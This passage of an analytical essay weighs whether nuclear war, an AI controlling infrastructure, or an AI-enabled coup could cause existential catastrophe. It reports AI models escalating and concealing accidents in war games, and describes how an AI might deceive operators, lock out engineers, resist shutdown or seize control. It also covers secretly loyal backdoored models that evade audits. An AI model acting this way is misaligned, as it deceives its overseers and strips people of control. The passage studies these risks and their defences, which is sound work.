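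Meanwhile, armed forces are adopting AI. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He was referring to the analysis of large streams of data, not to launch decisions. The promises therefore cover only part of the danger, because a human could make the final decision and still be acting on a false warning, bad advice or fear for the submarines.

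### What AI models do in simulated crises

Since researchers can't test AI in a real nuclear crisis, they use war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models run imaginary countries, with eight countries in each game. All five showed some escalation, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive.

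In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a longer and more elaborate game. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

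Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a number from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only written descriptions.

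The game also included accidents. Whenever a model chose an option at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an option one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent about one.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose one. The mildest option the models chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7% of their moves. When they de-escalated, they reduced the violence without conceding anything to the other side.

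News reports disagree about what happened in 95% of the games because their sources give two versions. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the figure for signalling in its headline but quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use, meaning smaller weapons used against military targets. Payne's paper also contains both statements. His results by model help to settle the matter, because each model played 14 sides and his percentages therefore convert into whole numbers.

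| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | All sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above (125+) | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 41 of 42 (98%) |
| Limited nuclear use or above (450+) | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 32 of 42 (76%) |
| Threat against cities or above (850+) | 9 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 18 of 42 (43%) |
| Full strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 3 of 42 (7%) |

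Only one side in one game never signalled, so both sides signalled in 20 of 21 games, or 95%. The other 95% counts games in which at least one side reached level 450, the level of nuclear use. That is also possible, because the 32 sides that did so (76%) could be spread over 20 games. But it overstates nuclear use, because Payne ranked the threats at levels 850 and 950 above 450, so a model that threatened cities without firing anything counts as having passed 450. Somewhat fewer than 95% of games may therefore have included an actual strike.

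Full-scale nuclear war was rare, and only one of the three cases was deliberate. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a game. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and an accident raised its choice to full-scale war.

Reported figures also differ on how often opponents backed off. Payne's text gives 25% after any nuclear-level action, including mere signals, and 18% after actions at level 450 or above. His table for the higher level shows 4 cases in 28, or 14%. The table is the better source because it shows the counts, but with only 28 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 31%. All the figures support the conclusion that nuclear pressure usually failed to make these opponents de-escalate.

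GPT-5.2 passed level 450 in about 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. Payne acknowledges that he can't separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. This is a serious limitation, because the models were told in one deadline scenario that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered".

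The rules also encouraged escalation. In each turn, the side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and enough territory won the game. Concessions therefore tended to lose territory, which may partly explain why the models made none. The models lost forces in a nuclear exchange, but the score did not include dead civilians or a ruined climate. No humans played the same game, so we can't tell whether they would have behaved better.

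The game does show that a model can appear restrained in one setting and become aggressive in another, so a few calm tests are poor evidence of safety. It also casts doubt on the assumption that models will always look for a peaceful way out. But it can't show how likely a real war is. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and a real command system includes officers, procedures and a leader who expects to live with the consequences. The results are most relevant to AI advice, and matter there only if leaders follow it. The experiments give a reason to worry that AI would raise p, the chance of each further step up the escalation ladder that produces heavy tails, but they don't measure p.

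### From explosions to famine

A nuclear war would immediately kill many people, possibly hundreds of millions, through blast, heat and radiation. Most estimates of billions of deaths depend on what happens afterwards.

Nuclear explosions over cities would start huge fires that would produce soot. Rain would wash most of the soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reached the stratosphere, above the weather, could remain for years. Sunlight would heat this soot and make it rise higher, and winds would spread it around the world. Less sunlight would reach the ground, so the land would cool quickly, rainfall would change and harvests would fail, including in countries that were not bombed.

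Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) followed this chain in a *Nature Food* study. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model and used the results to simulate crops and fisheries. They then estimated how many people each country could feed by the end of the second year, assuming international food trade had stopped.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons in the illustrative war | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
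|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the last represents a war between the United States and Russia. In every row, hunger threatens far more people than the explosions kill. In the largest war, global crop production, measured in calories, falls by about 90% within three to four years.

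Much of the uncertainty in these figures comes from the amount of soot they assume. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review commissioned by the US Congress, examined the whole chain from the use of weapons to the resulting deaths and found that every step adds uncertainty. Nobody knows how many weapons the combatants would use or where. Researchers have poor data on how much material in modern cities could burn, and existing models can't reliably predict how fires would spread through rubble. Researchers are also unsure how high the smoke would rise and how much of it rain would remove. Finally, the number of deaths depends on how governments, markets and trade networks react.

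The committee did no modelling of its own and did not match particular wars to particular outcomes. It suggested four scenarios for future studies, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. It also judged that a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it.

Two thousand is less than half of the 4,400 weapons in the largest war that Xia and colleagues considered, but 2,000 weapons would not necessarily produce less than half the soot. In their scenarios, each of the 500 weapons in the fifth row produces about 94,000 tonnes of soot, while each of the 4,400 in the last row produces about 34,000. At those rates, 2,000 weapons would produce about 70 million to 190 million tonnes. They would produce far less if most of them hit missile silos and bases away from cities, so the choice of targets can matter more than the number of warheads.

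Scientists disagree most sharply about how high the soot would rise. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues, most of them at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small weapons. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, their climate model produced cooling similar to that in earlier studies. But when they also simulated the fires, most of the soot stayed too low to last, and the effect on the climate was much smaller. Researchers who had predicted severe cooling replied that the simulated target area contained too little flammable material.

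In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) traces the division back to the 1980s. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, and scientists at weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. Ross argues that the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because a first strike is a less credible strategy if the war would starve the attacker's own population. That interest is a reason to examine their work closely, but it isn't evidence about how high smoke rises. Ross also accepts that criticism of the civilian studies can be legitimate. A United Nations scientific panel is due to publish its assessment in 2027.

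The National Academies avoided taking sides. As Ross reads their report, existing studies largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause substantial cooling, but conflict on whether that much would get there. Billions of deaths are therefore a credible but unproven result of a large war against cities. A war could also kill enormous numbers of people without severe cooling if it cut off the fuel, fertilizer and trade that food supplies depend on.

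### Would anyone survive?

Even the worst case in the table isn't extinction. Xia and colleagues used the 2010 world population of about 6.7 billion, and subtracting the direct deaths and everyone without food leaves roughly a billion people. Australia and New Zealand would still grow enough to feed their own populations, although they would probably face many refugees.

The calculation omits radioactive fallout, crop damage from extra ultraviolet light, and shortages of fuel and fertilizer, all of which would increase the death toll. The National Academies also excluded fallout. But Xia and colleagues assume that farmers don't switch to hardier crops and that nobody scales up foods that need less warmth or light, such as seaweed and mushrooms, so they may have overestimated the famine in countries that could still organize a response.

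It is particularly hard to explain how famine could cause extinction, because famine eases as the population falls. A harvest that could feed only a tenth of a country's people could feed all the survivors once nine-tenths had died, provided the harvest did not shrink with the workforce. Stored food, fish and livestock would also last longer with fewer people to feed. To cause extinction, the war would have to kill even the communities best placed to survive. These include remote islanders and the people in shelters and submarines whom Cotton-Barratt and colleagues identify as hard for any catastrophe to reach.

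One argument for taking extinction seriously is that the models cover one kind of damage at a time. Cold, fallout, ultraviolet light, lawlessness and the loss of modern medicine would arrive together, and nobody has experienced such a combination. Survivors might also fight over the remaining farmland. This is a reason to hesitate before putting the probability at zero, but it doesn't explain how the combination would kill well-supplied people on several distant islands at once. A deadly epidemic among weakened survivors might do more, but extinction would then depend on a replicating pathogen, so this would no longer be a route without replication.

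### Would the survivors recover?

Permanent collapse is a more plausible endpoint than extinction, because it requires only that people never rebuild. But survivors might have a very long time to rebuild. Most of the soot would fall out of the atmosphere within about a decade, and the cooling would eventually end, although the oceans would take longer to warm again. If only a million people survived and their number grew by 0.5% a year, the population would return to 8 billion in about 1,800 years, which is very short compared with how long the Earth may remain habitable.

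Unlike their ancestors, survivors would also have books, tools, domesticated crops and huge quantities of refined metal in the ruins. Some countries, particularly in the southern hemisphere, might keep their governments and much of their industry. All this supports Bostrom's expectation of an eventual recovery.

But even a large surviving population might not rebuild an advanced civilization. People farmed for thousands of years before the first industrial revolution, which happened only once and then spread. A second one might be harder because people have already burned much of the most accessible coal and oil. Survivors might remain at subsistence level indefinitely. A rebuilt civilization might also fight another nuclear war, or suffer an unrelated disaster while it was still weak.

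None of these arguments is decisive. The loss of easy fuel might slow industrialization without preventing it, because people could use charcoal, running water and wind. Societies recovered from the Black Death, but their institutions, farms and climate had remained largely intact. Nobody has observed a recovery from the collapse of a global industrial civilization.

Greaves's definition helps to show how much the pessimist has to prove. Let r be the probability that survivors never recover. Assume for simplicity that permanent collapse would be worth about as little as extinction, and that a full recovery would restore the value the future had before the war. The war would then destroy a fraction r of the value that extinction would destroy, and it would count as an existential catastrophe only if

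r > α

If α is 90%, as Greaves suggests, the chance of permanent failure would have to exceed 90%. Even if α were 50%, failure would have to be more likely than recovery. The evidence from soot and crop models doesn't support a figure that high. A smaller r would still matter a great deal. If r were 5%, a nuclear war would carry a 1-in-20 risk of an existential catastrophe, even though the war itself would not yet be one.

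### What takes the place of replication

A nuclear war could do enormous harm without replication. Governments have already built the warheads, and escalation can turn the use of one into the use of thousands. The atmosphere could also carry soot to countries that took no part in the war and cause famine there. If the claim were that only a replicating harm can kill billions of people, nuclear war would be a strong counterexample, weakened mainly by the dispute about soot.

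Persistence is much harder to replace. An arsenal is finite, and a war would probably destroy many of the factories and launch systems needed to continue it. The soot would eventually fall and the famine would ease. Unlike a pathogen, nuclear weapons can't spread later to the few communities that survive. The damage would be permanent only if something else prevented recovery, such as exhausted resources, repeated wars or a social order that never allows rebuilding.

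For that reason, nuclear war is a contested counterexample to the claim that existential catastrophe requires replication. It is weakest if "existential" means extinction, and stronger if the term includes irreversible collapse. But the argument for irreversible collapse depends on what survivors could achieve over thousands of years, which neither war games nor climate models can predict.

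## Could one AI system in control of key infrastructure do it?

Control of infrastructure can be used repeatedly, unlike a nuclear arsenal, which runs out with use. An AI system that ran a country's power grid could cut off a city's electricity, restore it when the city cooperated, and cut it off again the next time people resisted. Control of communications, payments or heavy industry would give it similar power.

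In this scenario, one AI system is given or seizes control of infrastructure that everyone depends on. The harm comes from that control, so the system doesn't need to copy itself, although the "one system" might in practice consist of many instances. To be existential, the harm would have to affect nearly everyone and persist, or be impossible to repair. Real outages suggest that affecting a great many people is much easier than keeping them affected.

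### How one failure causes others

An AI system wouldn't need to control every power station to black out a country, because one failure can cause others. Sienicki and Sienicki call this propagation and distinguish it from common-mode failure, in which many services fail together because they share a weakness.

In a simple example, six towns, A to F, each have a power station and a control server. The station needs the server to run, and the server needs electricity from the station. Power lines join the towns in a row from A to F. Data cables run from A to B, C and D, and from C to E and F. A station or server works only while it is connected to the largest surviving group in its own network. Then the power station in B breaks down.

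| Step | What fails | Why | Towns still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | The station breaks down and its server loses power | A, C, D, E, F |
| 2 | A | Its only power line ran to B | C, D, E, F |
| 3 | D | Its only data cable ran to A | C, E, F |
| 4 | C | Its power lines ran to B and D | E, F |
| 5 | E and F | Their only data cables ran to C | None |

One broken station shut down everything because the stations and servers depended on each other. If they had not, the breakdown would have cut off power in A and B but left all six servers running.

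This example is rigged, since the cables run exactly where they do the most damage. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, solved the problem for two very large networks with random connections, in which each node (a station or a server, for example) depends on one partner in the other network. Let a be the average number of connections per node, p the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, and P the share still working when the cascade ends. If both networks have the same a, their solution simplifies to

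P = p(1 − e^(−aP))²

For a single network with no partner, the equation is the same without the square:

P = p(1 − e^(−aP))

The expression in brackets is the chance that a surviving node is still connected to the core of its own network. In the paired networks both partners must be connected, so the chance is squared. Squaring it has a large effect, as the solutions for a = 4 show.

| Nodes lost in the initial failure | Still working, single network | Still working, paired networks |
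|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually as the initial damage increases. The paired networks seem to hold up almost as well at first, but when the initial loss rises from 38% to 39%, the share still working drops from 37% to zero. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, likewise describes isolated networks declining continuously and interdependent ones collapsing abruptly. An operator who watched only the early damage could therefore get little warning of a collapse.

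Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few highly connected hubs, which usually helps a single network withstand random failures, can make paired networks more vulnerable. Most random failures miss the hubs, but in paired networks a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it.

In the model, the initial failures are random. An AI system could choose its targets, so it might need to disable far fewer than 39% of the nodes. In other respects the model is too pessimistic. It assumes that every node depends completely on its partner, that nobody repairs anything, and that any fragment cut off from the core stops working. Real networks have backup supplies, and engineers can sometimes run an isolated fragment by itself. The model helps explain how far a failure can spread, but not how long it would last, because it leaves out repair.

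A cascade resembles replication because one failure leads to several more, and Buldyrev and colleagues analyse it with the mathematics of branching processes. But a cascade spreads the loss of a service, so it can't reach anything that doesn't depend on the network. Once engineers have restarted the network, no hidden copies remain to bring it down again.

### Two outages that spread quickly and ended

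On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a bug in the company's checking software let through a file that made Windows crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, or about 109,000 a minute. Every copy of the file came directly from CrowdStrike, not from another infected computer.

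Those devices made up less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some factories and ports briefly closed. Where the machines were used evidently mattered more than how many there were. Microsoft, quoted in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*, said the disruption was wide because businesses that run many critical services use CrowdStrike.

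*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which it had data. The researchers probed the hospitals' systems over the internet, which showed whether a service had stopped responding but not whether any patient was harmed. About 58% of the services whose recovery they timed were back within six hours, and about 8% took more than two days.

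Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed, so someone had to go to each one and repair it by hand. Even so, CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a cascade in the stricter sense. Voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high and generators disconnected, which pushed the voltage higher and made more generators disconnect. Digital Substation, a trade publication, says the cascade took about 90 seconds and cut off all demand on both national grids, more than 31,000 megawatts.

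Grid operators normally plan for the loss of any one major component, a rule known as N-1. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, blamed the blackout of 28 April 2025 on a build-up of circumstances that went far beyond this rule. A European panel of 49 experts also found many interacting causes, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* by ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such events "normal accidents". He argued that in complex, tightly coupled systems, small failures will sometimes combine into a disaster that nobody foresaw.

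Power returned fairly quickly. Power Peak Digest reports that engineers had fully restored the Portuguese transmission system by 00:22 the next morning and the Spanish one by 04:00. In Portugal they started isolated sections of the grid without outside power and used them to restore the rest, which the network model rules out. The repair still took more than 600 times as long as the collapse. But apart from brief disruption in a small area of south-west France, the rest of Europe saw no significant disturbance.

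Both outages were widespread but short, so a failure that reaches many systems doesn't necessarily last. They were also accidents that nobody was trying to prolong. CrowdStrike wanted its customers' computers to work, and the Spanish and Portuguese engineers controlled their own equipment and had working grids in neighbouring countries. An AI system in control of a grid might lock the engineers out, mislead them about the fault or disconnect each section as they restarted it. In a worldwide outage, no neighbouring grid could help. The outages show that people can repair large failures quickly when nothing opposes them, but they are weak evidence about a failure that an intelligent system is working to maintain.

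### Could such a system kill everyone?

Blackouts alone are unlikely to cause extinction, because some people live with little or no electricity. But an AI system in control of weapons, laboratories or factories would have other options. RAND Corporation researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined three of them in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025).

Vermeer's team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would refute it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

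The first scenario was nuclear war. The RAND team considered an AI that a government builds into its launch decisions, one that deceives the people who make those decisions, and one that takes control of the weapons without permission. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every warhead in the world. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

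The second scenario was a pandemic of engineered pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. He thinks the death rate could be even closer to 100%. But communities would isolate themselves when they saw what was happening, and an AI would have to reach them too.

The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. The team judged that ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, even if AI made it worse, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world produces in a year, would leave nowhere humans could live.

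The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's verdict on each scenario.

| Scenario | Prospects for survivors | RAND's verdict | Does the harmful agent replicate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear warheads | Some people would probably survive | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | No |
| Engineered pathogens | Isolated communities might survive | Not shown to be a likely extinction risk, but not ruled out | Yes |
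| Potent greenhouse gases | No habitable refuge would remain | A true extinction threat, though AI's role is unclear | No |

The scenario that leaves no habitable refuge is industrial, and nothing in it replicates. Factories produce a chemically stable gas that spreads throughout the atmosphere, persists, and changes the climate of the whole planet. RAND was less definite about the pathogens because they have to reach people, and some people would hide.

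The gas also has the persistence that a nuclear war lacks. If a substance leaves the atmosphere at a constant rate and stays there for T years on average, the share remaining after t years is

e^(−t/T)

Only about 0.2% of soot that stays in the atmosphere for 5 years on average would be left after 30 years. If a gas stayed for 1,000 years on average, 97% of it would remain after 30 years and 90% after a century. Survivors might outlast a nuclear winter on stored food, but nobody could store enough to outlast the gas.

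This is a strong counterexample to the claim that only a replicating harm could physically cause extinction, but a much weaker one to the claim about AI, because the RAND team acknowledged that they couldn't say how AI would bring it about. An industry that large needs sites, workers, suppliers and energy, and would have to escape international monitoring until it was too late to stop. A defender of the replication thesis could also point out that "no habitable region" refers to the natural environment, and that some people might live in sealed, cooled shelters. They would need food, power and spare parts for centuries, so their survival is unlikely, but a climate calculation can't rule it out.

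### What an AI would need

The RAND team identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction. It would need extinction as an objective, because none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would have to persuade or deceive people so that they helped it and didn't discover its plan. And it would have to keep operating without humans to maintain it. Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but people could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

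Control of infrastructure directly meets only one of the four requirements. It would make some of the others easier to meet, since a system that carried most of the world's communications would have many chances to deceive people. But it would not give the AI the objective, and it might make the AI depend more on human labour, because power stations and factories need constant maintenance.

The maintenance requirement exists because killing most people may be easier than killing the last few. If an AI released a pathogen, the people who kept its data centres supplied with electricity would die too. The RAND report says the infrastructure on which AI now depends "would almost certainly shut down". The AI could then no longer pursue the survivors.

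This reasoning fits the gas scenario less well. The Sociable's separate list of capabilities for that scenario includes the objective, large-scale manufacturing and concealment, but not survival without maintainers. That omission makes sense because once enough gas was in the air, it would keep heating the planet even if the AI stopped working. The AI would need human workers until production ended, but not afterwards if it placed no value on its own survival.

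### An AI in no hurry

Critics of the RAND study replied that it had set too demanding a test, because conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, roughly 0.01%, and the country surrendered. An AI could likewise take control by showing its strength and disabling those who might resist. Once in control, it could use any method and take as long as it liked if it wanted humanity gone.

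The critics are right that control needs far less violence than extinction. Their reply also exposes a gap in the study, which tested whether an AI could kill everyone while humanity was still free to resist, not whether it could do so after taking control. But the Dutch example supports only half of their argument. The bombing shows that a conqueror can gain control with relatively little violence, yet that control lasted only five years, until Germany lost the war. A worldwide takeover, however, would leave no outside power to liberate anyone.

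A patient AI would still need maintainers. As long as it depends on people to repair turbines, mine metals and replace chips, it can't kill them all without destroying itself. It would first have to build machines that could do this work and repair one another. While it tried, people would have chances to sabotage it, strike or find a flaw.

A simple model describes this race. Suppose the AI has a constant chance g of becoming independent of human labour in any short period, and people have a constant chance h of regaining control. If either event ends the race, the chance that the AI wins is

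g / (g + h)

If the two chances are equal, the AI wins half the time. If people are five times as likely to regain control in any given period, the AI wins one time in six. The result depends on the ratio of g to h, so being willing to wait longer doesn't improve the AI's odds. To improve them, it would have to automate faster or make human resistance less likely to succeed.

Better robots would raise g. A RAND paper on the convergence of advanced robotics and AI finds no straightforward way for regulators to limit risky combinations of capabilities without hindering innovation. Control of infrastructure would lower h, because an AI that could cut off food, money and communications could punish resistance and make it hard to organize. The maintenance requirement is therefore a good reason to doubt that extinction would quickly follow a takeover, but a weaker reason to think it never would.

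An AI could permanently disempower humanity while still depending on human labour, by leaving billions of people alive to maintain it but denying them any influence over their future. Some of those workers could gain leverage by threatening to stop, but each would have to trust that others would join in. If the AI could indefinitely prevent them from cooperating, the outcome would be an existential catastrophe by the definitions of Bostrom, Ord and Greaves, even if nobody starved.

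### What must fail before control becomes permanent

An AI system that seized infrastructure would have to get past several barriers before the effects became permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss most of these barriers for AI failures in general, and the barriers apply to this case as follows.

| Barrier | What would have to go wrong |
|---|---|
| Limits on access | The AI can operate critical equipment, or people and software act on its outputs without checking them |
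| Containment | Disruption crosses regions and sectors, and backups fail for the same reasons as the main systems |
| Detection | Nobody recognizes the danger or finds its source in time |
| Shutdown | People can't stop every relevant component, or can't manage without the services the AI runs |
| Coordination | People and equipment are available, but nobody can organize them |
| Recovery | People never restore essential services or regain authority over them |

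The 2025 blackout was contained near the French border. Containment failed in 2024, when CrowdStrike sent the same file to its customers without first testing it on a small group. The company later promised to release such updates in stages. Precautions like this are inexpensive and would also limit an AI system that tried to disrupt many organizations at once through a single supplier.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a single action by an AI could start a cascade that continues after the AI is shut down, just as the computers stayed broken after CrowdStrike withdrew its file. Dependence could also make people unwilling to shut the AI down. An organization may have the legal right and the physical means to switch off an AI system, but no other way to run its hospitals or pay its staff. The AI could then stay in place without using force, because each year removing it would look worse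 than keeping it for another year. Such dependence comes closest to giving control of infrastructure the persistence that a replicator gets from its copies.

A single event could disable several barriers at once, so multiplying their individual chances of failure would understate the risk. If each of the six had an independent 10% chance of failing, all six would fail together one time in a million. Adding a 1% chance of an event that disables them all raises the chance of total failure to just over 1%, about 10,000 times higher. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards may share communications, institutions or sources of information. An AI in control of communications could make several safeguards fail together, since detection, shutdown, coordination and recovery all require people to communicate.

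Some of these barriers are already weak. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that governments lack a common framework for responding to a loss of control and that experts disagree about the best warning signs. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of US exercises in which participants played senior national security officials responding to a "robot insurgency". The scenario was run four times, which is useful practice but a weak test of whether a real response would work.

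The AI systems needed for such a seizure don't seem to exist yet. Current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so the limits of current systems offer little reassurance about later ones.

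Recovery is the last barrier, and probably the hardest for an AI to overcome everywhere. A long worldwide outage could kill enormous numbers of people by interrupting supplies of water, food and medicine. But, as after a nuclear war, the survivors would still have tools and knowledge to start rebuilding. To make the loss permanent, an AI would have to find and stop every serious attempt to build a new generator, radio network or government for as long as people kept trying, which is similar to a problem human dictators face.

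## Could a small group use AI to take power and never lose it?

Every human dictator has depended on people who could refuse to obey. Soldiers must fire when ordered, officials must collect taxes, and workers must produce the government's food, fuel and weapons. A ruler can punish those who refuse, but needs other people to do the punishing. In the 16th century, Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him. The economist Bryan Caplan (2008) quotes a 20th-century version from Ludwig von Mises, who thought that any statesman, autocratic or elected, was doomed if he antagonized public opinion.

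Mises exaggerated, since Stalin's government starved millions of its own people and stayed in power. An unpopular ruler can survive, but only with the cooperation of certain people, above all those with weapons. In Chile, Salvador Allende's coalition raised its share of the vote from 36% in 1970 to 44% in March 1973. Six months later the armed forces overthrew him, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* concludes that he could have done little to stop them from defecting.

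### What AI would change

Large plots need many people, which makes them hard to keep secret. Suppose each member of a plot has an independent 0.5% chance of exposing it. The chance that none of n members does so is 0.995^n, which is about 95% for 10 people but 0.7% for 1,000. Real plotters choose people they trust, and one person's refusal can encourage others, so the figures are only illustrative. But they show why plotters would want AI to do work that would otherwise require hundreds more people.

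The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. If AI could do most of the work, the leaders of a project that size would no longer have to convince a large workforce that the goal was acceptable. Ordinary people would also lose influence if machines did all the economic and military work, because a strike wouldn't deprive the regime of anything it needed and the army couldn't join an uprising out of sympathy.

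AI systems might also refuse illegal orders. Developers could train them to do so, and such training might even make them refuse more reliably than human soldiers. But in an army of 100,000 people, each soldier can decide separately whether to obey, whereas all the robots running one AI model are likely to make the same choice. Whoever controls the model's training could therefore decide in advance whether the whole army would obey.

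### How a coup could work

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several routes to such a coup in *AI-enabled coups* (2025).

A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems trained to obey one person rather than the law. Each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency measure. The leader could then ignore a court ruling or cancel an election, and order the AI systems to arrest anyone who objected. The soldiers and officials who might have refused to make the arrests would already have lost their jobs.

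Even without AI, sitting leaders often succeed when they try to seize more power. According to *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, sitting leaders attempted 106 "autocoups" (illegal extensions of their own power) between 1945 and 2020, and 86 succeeded. Leaders made these attempts in countries where they thought they could succeed, so the same rate wouldn't apply to a well-established democracy.

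People who build AI have a second route. An executive or engineer could secretly train a model to serve them while it behaved normally in tests. The model could then help to train later models and pass the same loyalty on to them. Eventually the armed forces might buy one of these models and put it in charge of weapons. On a signal, or when it detected a good opportunity, the model would use those weapons for the person it secretly served.

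Researchers have begun to test whether secret loyalties in AI models can be detected. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) presents what it describes as the first models with secret loyalties, built at three sizes. Auditors examined the models using only their outputs, with five different levels of access and information. They did better once they knew whom a model was loyal to, but detection remained low overall. Monitoring the training data worked much better and reliably identified the examples planted to create the loyalty.

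That is encouraging only if someone independent can inspect the data. An outside attacker who slipped examples into a company's dataset might well get caught, but the head of the company might control both the dataset and the people checking it. The results show that these loyalties are possible and hard to detect from outside, but the models were built for an experiment, so they aren't evidence that any developer has built a model with such a loyalty for actual use.

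The remaining route depends on having much better AI than anyone else. If AI began to improve AI, a company or government agency could gain a large lead and keep its best systems to itself. A few people with access could use them to plan strategy, design weapons, manipulate officials and find security flaws. Hacking would be especially useful because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out, a cyberattack can give the attacker control of a country's weapons, while most other attacks only destroy them.

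A coup might need only a small force. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Better AI could help plotters choose when to act, isolate loyal commanders and convince everyone else that the coup had already succeeded.

A group might even take power without an open coup. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, an AI company called Apex gains three of the nine seats on a US government council and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2035, the executives of Apex and a second company have AI systems that draft most proposals, evaluate the alternatives and determine what other council members see. The executives could take over the council but don't need to, because it already does what they want.

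Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend different defences for each route to seizing power. Rules on government use of AI could require military systems to obey the law, auditors could check systems for secret loyalties, and sharing access to the strongest systems could prevent a small group from monopolizing them. Governments could also buy critical AI from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems wouldn't affect the rest.

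### Reasons a seizure might fail

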